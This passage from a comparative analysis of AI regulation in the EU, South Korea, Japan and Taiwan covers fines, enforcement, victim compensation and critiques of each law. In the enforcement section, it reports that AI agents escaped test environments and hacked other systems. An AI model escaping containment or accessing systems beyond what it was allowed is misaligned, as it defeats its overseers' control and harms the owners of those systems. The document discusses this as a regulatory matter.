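That committee has begun to influence legislation. Members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. On 6 November 2026 the committee decided that ministries should generally amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, as Kim (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It wants clearer standards for companies rather than more duties. It would still support rapid legislation if misuse of AI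 posed a real threat to people's lives or basic rights that existing law could not deal with. Defence and national security, which the Basic Act leaves out, may get a separate law.

Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters resembles the Taiwanese committee more than it does MSIT. The prime minister leads it, and all the other cabinet ministers are members. It mainly prepares the national AI plan and coordinates ministries. An expert panel advises on strategy. At its sixth meeting, on 26 June 2026, the members present included academics, a lawyer and executives from Sony, NEC and the AI start-up Sakana AI, according to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan therefore gets advice from some of the companies its policy affects. Their practical knowledge is useful, but their advice doesn't replace inspections.

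### A chatbot that hides what it is

Suppose a company with worldwide turnover of €1 billion builds a generative AI chatbot for customer service. It operates the chatbot in all four jurisdictions and lets customers believe they are writing to a person.

In the EU, this breaches a transparency duty that took effect on 2 August 2026. A national authority can demand documents, order the company to correct the problem and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Here the limit is €30 million, which is 3% of the company's turnover.

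South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can investigate a company that fails to tell users in advance that its product uses generative AI, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) without first ordering a correction. If a company breaches a duty on high-impact AI, for example by selling loan-screening software without a risk-management plan, MSIT must first order it to fix the breach and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is the same in both cases, whatever the company's turnover.

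Japan's AI Promotion Act creates no binding duty to disclose the chatbot. Article 16 allows the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and to respond with guidance, advice and information. The government can publish its findings, which may worry a well-known consumer brand more than a small software supplier. The company must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no fine for refusing.

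In Taiwan, the company hasn't broken the Basic Act, because the transparency principle in Article 4 is addressed to the government. Consumer or advertising law might apply if the company misled customers about what they were buying.

Other laws can still impose larger fines than an AI law does. If hiring software led a Taiwanese employer to reject applicants because of their sex, the employer could be fined NT$300,000 to NT$1.5 million under the Employment Service Act. The upper figure, roughly $50,000, is more than twice the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The labour ministry would have difficulty proving discrimination, however, because Taiwan's Basic Act does not require the employer to keep records of how the software ranked applicants.

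The next table shows the maximum fines for the company with €1 billion in turnover.

| Law | Breach | Rule | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | €70 million |
| EU | High-risk, transparency or general-purpose model duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €30 million |
| EU | Misleading information given to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €10 million |
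| South Korea | No advance notice, no required domestic representative, or an ignored order | Fixed ceiling | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Any | No fines | None |
| Taiwan | Any | No fines under the Basic Act | None |

In the first two rows, the EU's percentages exceed the fixed amounts only when turnover is above €500 million, because 7% of €500 million is €35 million and 3% is €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. These are maximum fines, and authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even so, the EU's limit for the hidden chatbot is more than a thousand times South Korea's.

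A large company could treat the Korean fine as a minor expense. An order to stop a service is harder to ignore because it can cost the company far more in lost business. EU authorities can also take a dangerous system off the market.

### Enforcement in practice

South Korea's MSIT is generally holding back investigations and fines during the grace period, except in serious cases such as deaths or grave violations of rights. The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, so it may continue after 22 January 2027, when that year ends. An extension would fit the strategy committee's wish to clarify standards first, but it would also leave the disputed meaning of "high-impact" untested for longer.

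EU enforcement is further along for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026, as Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce risks or restrict the model's availability. Fines for high-risk systems cannot begin until the postponed duties take effect. The Korean law firm Hwawoo, which Lee and Nam quote, advises companies to use the extra time to classify and document their systems, since only the deadlines have changed.

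The Commission may soon make its first major use of the new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the EU Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that escapes from a closed test is hard to classify because the developer meant to contain it but it affected real systems. Much may also depend on whether the model was already on the market, because the exemption for product testing applies only before release. An investigation could clarify this even if it ended without a fine.

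In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, but X could have refused without breaking the AI Promotion Act. The government would then have had to use other laws, such as those on defamation or obscene images, which target particular acts rather than the design of a chatbot.

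Lee and Li reported in May 2026 that there had been no enforcement under Taiwan's Basic Act, which imposes no duties on companies for regulators to enforce.

### What an injured person can claim

Fines go to the state, so people harmed by AI must claim compensation separately. Of the four laws, only Taiwan's (Article 17) directs the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI and to set up a system of relief, compensation or insurance.

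The Act doesn't specify what form that system should take. Its word for compensation, 補償, usually refers in Taiwanese law to payments that don't depend on wrongdoing, so a fund for victims would fit the text well. Taiwan already has such a fund for people harmed by the proper use of legal medicines. But Article 17 doesn't itself entitle anyone to money. Until the government implements it, victims have to rely on ordinary law.

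Chambers uses a self-driving car as an example. A person injured by the car might sue its user as the "driver" under the Civil Code, but would have to convince the court that someone who wasn't steering counts as one. A general negligence claim requires proof that the user was at fault. The Consumer Protection Act offers a more promising claim against the manufacturer, which is liable unless it proves that the car met the safety standards one could reasonably expect when it was released. The manufacturer might still avoid liability under the Act if the car was safe when sold and a later software update made it dangerous.

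Article 17's research exemption would cover the same car while the developer tests it in a laboratory, but not once it is on a public road. The exemption does not remove ordinary liability, so a technician injured in the laboratory could still sue under the Civil Code.

The EU's AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to damages either, but a separate directive on product liability does more for them than Taiwan's current law. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects caused by updates under their control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.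 The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. They don't help a job applicant unfairly rejected by software, because discrimination alone isn't damage under the directive. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, but she would need a claim under national discrimination or data protection law to get compensation. The Commission had proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

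South Korea's Basic Act contains little about compensation. Kim reports that Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act doesn't adequately divide responsibility between the developer of an AI system and the company that operates it. He is most concerned about AI agents and robots, which may take many steps before anyone notices an error. He wants companies to keep records that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident. He wants lawmakers to consider who should pay when later training or an update makes a model defective, and to work out how existing compensation law and insurance should apply, but to assess the costs of any new rules first.

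In Japan, a victim relies on the Civil Code and normally has to prove intent or negligence, damage, and a causal link between the conduct and the damage. The Product Liability Act removes the need to prove negligence but covers only movable goods. A person injured by a robot with defective software can therefore use the Act to sue the robot's manufacturer, but the Act does not cover harm caused by the same error in an online service.

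## Why each government chose its design, and what critics say

Taiwan's government saw AI mainly as an industry to build, and expected each ministry to handle the dangers in its own field. That explains much of what the Basic Act leaves out, including penalties and duties for companies. The EU, Japan and South Korea also wanted AI to grow, but they disagreed about how much binding law was needed for people to trust it.

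### Taiwan's "AI island"

When the Act passed, MODA said the government wanted to go beyond Taiwan's strength in semiconductors and combine hardware with software. The administration calls its goal an "AI island" and has planned ten major AI projects to reach it. Its priorities include robotics, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, Mok and Chu (2026) put the planned spending at more than NT$30 billion (about $950 million) in 2026 and possibly more than NT$100 billion over several years.

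Article 10 supports this policy by directing the government to help the AI industry through subsidies, investment and tax or financial benefits, and to publish a yearly report on the results. Article 11 lets sector regulators set up test environments for new AI products. MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* argues that the Act is lopsided, because the government can use these tools immediately through existing channels while most of the protections wait for later rules. This is largely right, though the promotional articles are also loosely worded. They set no amounts and entitle no company to a subsidy, and Article 9 limits AI spending to what the government can afford.

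The cabinet also decided against a new AI regulator, as the law firm K&L Gates reported in *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025). MODA would coordinate existing agencies instead. A good argument for this is that the health ministry knows far more about diagnostic software than a new agency would. The drawback is that nobody independent of the government's AI policy checks the result, since MODA both promotes the AI industry and writes the framework for judging its risks.

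### When laws conflict

The most disputed of the clauses promoting AI is a rule of interpretation in Article 11. If laws on AI development and use conflict with other laws, officials must give priority to new technologies and services, as long as the result respects the seven principles in Article 4.

An earlier version of this provision, in the NSTC's 2024 draft, said that the interpretation of other laws should "not hinder the development of new technologies". In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights warned that this could place the Act above the rules on personal data, financial supervision and medical devices. The enacted wording favours technology even more strongly. Chang (2026), a copyright scholar, writes in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* that it came from legislators' proposals, not the cabinet's bill.

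Chang doubts that the rule can do what the association fears. Taiwanese law gives a specific statute priority over a general one, and nothing lets a basic act override that order. For example, the National Library holds theses that some students have refused to publish. Chang thinks the library could not use Article 11 to train a language model on them, because this would breach the principles in Article 4. His argument is persuasive, but he also finds it unclear which laws the rule covers, so ministries may try to use it before a court settles the matter.

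Article 11 also directs the government to "provide" fair use (合理使用) for AI training. Chang objects that only parliament can write copyright exceptions and only courts can decide whether a particular use is fair. Taiwan's intellectual property office said in 2023 that training on copyrighted works involves copying them and needs the owners' permission. Mok and Chu want looser copyright rules so that TAIDE, Taiwan's own language model, can learn from more local material. Chang would rather have the government subsidise licence fees paid to authors, which Articles 9 to 11 would allow.

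### Rights that nobody can claim

The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal advocacy group, compared the 2024 draft to a train that can accelerate but has no brakes. It pointed out that the draft, unlike other basic acts in Taiwan, gave people no rights. The basic act on education protects students' right to learn and requires the government to offer relief when someone infringes that right. The one on indigenous peoples recognises rights to land and natural resources.

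Parliament met several of the foundation's other objections. Unlike the 2024 draft, the Act names a clear central authority and sets a deadline for reviewing existing laws. It also requires regulators to follow MODA's risk framework, which the draft said they "may" follow. The foundation feared that companies would use the research exemption to cover products on trial, but the exemption now ends when testing moves into real-world conditions.

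The main objection, that the Act doesn't define people's rights, still stands. Shortly before the Act passed, the foundation's *Is Anyone There?* listed the missing rights, including the rights to be informed, to receive an explanation of an automated decision, to opt out of such decisions and to obtain a remedy. The foundation also wanted the Act itself to ban some uses of AI, and it is still campaigning for rights to information, explanation and human review. Chang also considers the lack of defined rights, rather than the lack of penalties, the Act's greatest flaw.

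The government correctly replies that existing law still applies, but this only partly answers the objection. A rejected job applicant may have a discrimination claim, for example, but the Basic Act gives her no right to find out how the software ranked her. MODA's risk framework helps her only if the labour ministry chooses to require disclosure or complaint channels, and she cannot make it do so.

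The Taiwan Association for Human Rights was also concerned about the government's own use of AI. Its examples were a court project to draft criminal judgments, an opaque justice ministry tool for predicting reoffending, and a plan by the health insurer to work with Google to assess diabetes risk. Article 19 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to assess the risks of the AI they use. It doesn't require agencies to publish their findings, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how thorough the assessments were.

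### Three impact assessments

When parliament passed the Act, it also asked MODA and other agencies to assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. For the human rights assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), MODA collected 38 completed questionnaires from experts and agency representatives, who rated 18 situations from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity. MODA multiplied the two ratings, for a maximum score of 25. The table gives the top three results and three others relevant to the dispute about rights.

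| Rank | Situation | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes cyberattacks easier | 4.67 | 4.10 | 19.11 |
| 2 | AI generates illegal or harmful content | 4.39 | 4.32 | 18.96 |
| 3 | Deepfakes impersonate people | 4.55 | 4.09 | 18.60 |
| 6 | Decisions lack human review and a way to appeal | 4.40 | 3.90 | 17.16 |
| 11 | AI cannot explain a decision about someone | 4.50 | 3.45 | 15.53 |
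| 14 | Biased AI harms people's interests | 3.95 | 3.76 | 14.87 |

Deepfakes ranked in the top three in all three assessments, according to the Central News Agency. Unexplained decisions ranked only eleventh, although the experts considered them more likely than any other risk except cyberattacks and deepfakes. The experts rated unexplained decisions as less severe, perhaps because they usually do less harm to each person.

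These scores measure opinion, not how often harm occurs. MODA acknowledges that it had little time and heard little directly from the people AI affects most, which could have lowered the ranking of problems such as bias.

The assessment's discussion supports the critics more than its conclusions do. According to the discussion, people who cannot learn the reasons for a decision will struggle to challenge it, and discrimination spread over many cases is hard to notice and prove. Some experts doubted that human review helps much when staff nearly always follow the algorithm. In its response, MODA relies on existing laws, human rights working groups in the ministries and the risk framework. It leaves the experts' further proposals, such as checking for bias before deployment, for later study without committing to them.

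### Why Taiwan chose a light law

MediaLaws offers three explanations for the Act's design. The first is that Taiwan has never regulated digital services heavily. In 2022 its communications regulator proposed a law on online platforms modelled on the EU's, then shelved it after strong opposition on free speech grounds. The second is a tradition of close cooperation between government and industry to upgrade the economy. The third is security. Some analysts think that an indispensable role in AI, as well as in chips, would make attacking or coercing Taiwan more harmful to the aggressor.

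The first explanation is the most convincing. South Korea has much the same tradition of state-led industry, yet its AI law imposes duties and fines on companies, so the tradition cannot explain the difference. The security argument explains the subsidies better than it explains the missing rights, because giving job applicants a right to an explanation would not change the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories.

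A light law can also be a deliberate response to uncertainty. *The Taiwanese Way to AI Governance* (2026), a law review article on the draft, argues that a rigid, centralised system like the EU's may be premature for Taiwan because the risks of general-purpose AI are changing quickly. It proposes writing core principles such as transparency into statute and leaving technical matters to more flexible, expert-led procedures. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a right to an explanation, which legislators could grant without knowing how the next generation of models will work.

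### The EU's safeguards and their delay

Under Article 1, the EU Act aims to improve the single market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights against AI's harmful effects. Without a common law, a hiring tool might have to meet different requirements in each of the 27 member states. The Act lets a company sell throughout the Union by following one set of rules, which explains why the Act resembles EU product safety law.

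Industry's main complaint was that the rules were taking effect before companies could know how to follow them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission accepted part of this argument when it proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and technical standards are meant to make them concrete. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Those standards were late, and some member states were also late in designating their national authorities.

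The strongest objection is that people the high-risk rules are meant to protect, such as job applicants and borrowers, must wait 16 months longer for that protection. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some of the reasons for delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. The delay could also have lasting effects, because vendors get more time to qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market. A vendor that launches a hiring tool just before the duties start could avoid them for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. Frequent updates will bring many software products under the rules sooner, but vendors will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

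The Commission first wanted the starting date to depend on when standards became available, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may come before the standards are ready.

### Japan's bet on existing laws

In its one-page summary of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the law: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people are anxious about the technology. According to a 2024 government white paper, only about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The Cabinet Office wanted the new law to encourage innovation, while existing criminal and industry-specific laws dealt with most harms.

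Japan's parliament supported this approach. In a resolution on the bill, the upper house asked the government to consider both the benefits of wider AI use and ways to minimise risk. It also asked for research on alignment (making AI act in line with human values and aims) and for better public information about risks. The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, the day Taiwan's parliament passed its Act. The plan aims to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

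Existing laws work better when someone uses AI to commit a familiar wrong, such as fraud or defamation, than when the problem is a product's design, as the Grok case showed. The government's reasoning also contains a tension, because if anxiety keeps people from using AI, some binding safeguards might increase adoption. The government can reply that it is free to investigate serious cases and legislate later, and that early rules might discourage companies in a country that already has too few AI users. That reply is weaker if companies ignore the government's advice.

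### South Korea under attack from both sides

MSIT describes its approach as promoting AI with the minimum necessary regulation. Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025) that this meant almost no regulation. The ministry's draft decree added no new fields to the high-impact list, and its compute threshold was ten times the EU's. In its documents, MSIT compared the planned grace period to a regulatory moratorium. Min expected most AI regulation to come from South Korea's privacy law, which has a stronger enforcement agency.

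Min wrote before the law took effect, and the final rules are a little stricter than his account suggests. The grace period has exceptions for serious cases, and companies that use someone else's high-impact AI must still arrange human supervision. But the small fines and the narrow scope of the large-model rules support his main point.

Industry has complained more about uncertainty than about fines, especially over the criteria for high-impact AI. This complaint is compatible with Min's criticism of the fines. A start-up that cannot tell whether its product is high-impact has to pay for legal advice even if the eventual fine would be small, while a large company can afford both. Raising the fines would address Min's criticism but would not make the criteria clearer for start-ups.

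The first amendments to the law mainly promoted AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy goods and services, and a new scheme confirms which products count as AI for this purpose, according to Lee, the lawyer who gave the online shop example. The amendments also support people who have difficulty using AI. A further amendment, which Newspim reported in October, requires projects that build training data with government money to share the data through a central platform.

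Legislators proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August, some to tighten the law and others to loosen it (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). One would let the state designate AI models that threaten national security, and another would make companies set limits on what their AI agents may do. A third would add AI that assigns work to employees to the high-impact list. Others would reduce the burden on business, for example by removing the label requirement when AI only corrects colours or fills in a background. On the day the new purchasing rules began, one legislator proposed compulsory security reviews for public bodies that use AI.

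The national strategy committee tried to bring order to this in November by deciding to amend existing laws before writing new ones. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said consistent legislation would reassure the public and let companies plan, according to the Electronic Times. The committee also left room for a separate law on AI data centres, where it thinks quick legislation could help industry compete.

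On 30 November, researchers working with South Korea's media regulator presented plans for a separate AI user protection law, which Seo (2026) describes in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*. Under the committee's policy, the regulator will have to show that amending the AI Basic Act would not be enough. The new law would restrict chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence and require AI agents to ask before taking important actions. Fines would rise with a company's revenue, which would address one of Min's complaints. At the same meeting, a lawyer argued that companies should bear the burden of proof, because families suing over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot would struggle to prove the company was at fault. Another lawyer, from the AI company Wrtn, preferred to try voluntary rules first and warned against overlapping laws.

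### Could Taiwan's law be a model for Asia?

Other Asian governments have several AI laws to choose from as models. South Korea passed its law a year before Taiwan, and Japan passed its law seven months before Taiwan. Vietnam passed a binding law with risk classes in the same month as Taiwan. Mok and Chu think that Taiwan's Act could guide other Asian countries, "beginning with Japan", but they wrongly say that Japan has yet to legislate.

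Taiwan's most useful contribution is probably its common risk procedure, which sector regulators apply. A country with capable ministries and good sector laws could copy it without creating a large new agency. Where those laws are weak, regulators could use the procedure to find risks but would have few powers to reduce them.

The industrial half of the Act would be harder to copy, because it builds on a chip industry that almost no other country has. Mok and Chu themselves think the Act may fall short on digital rights, and they want civic groups to help write the safeguards. There is little evidence so far of how well the method works. The labour ministry's guidelines will be an early test of whether a regulator can turn MODA's procedure into clear advice.
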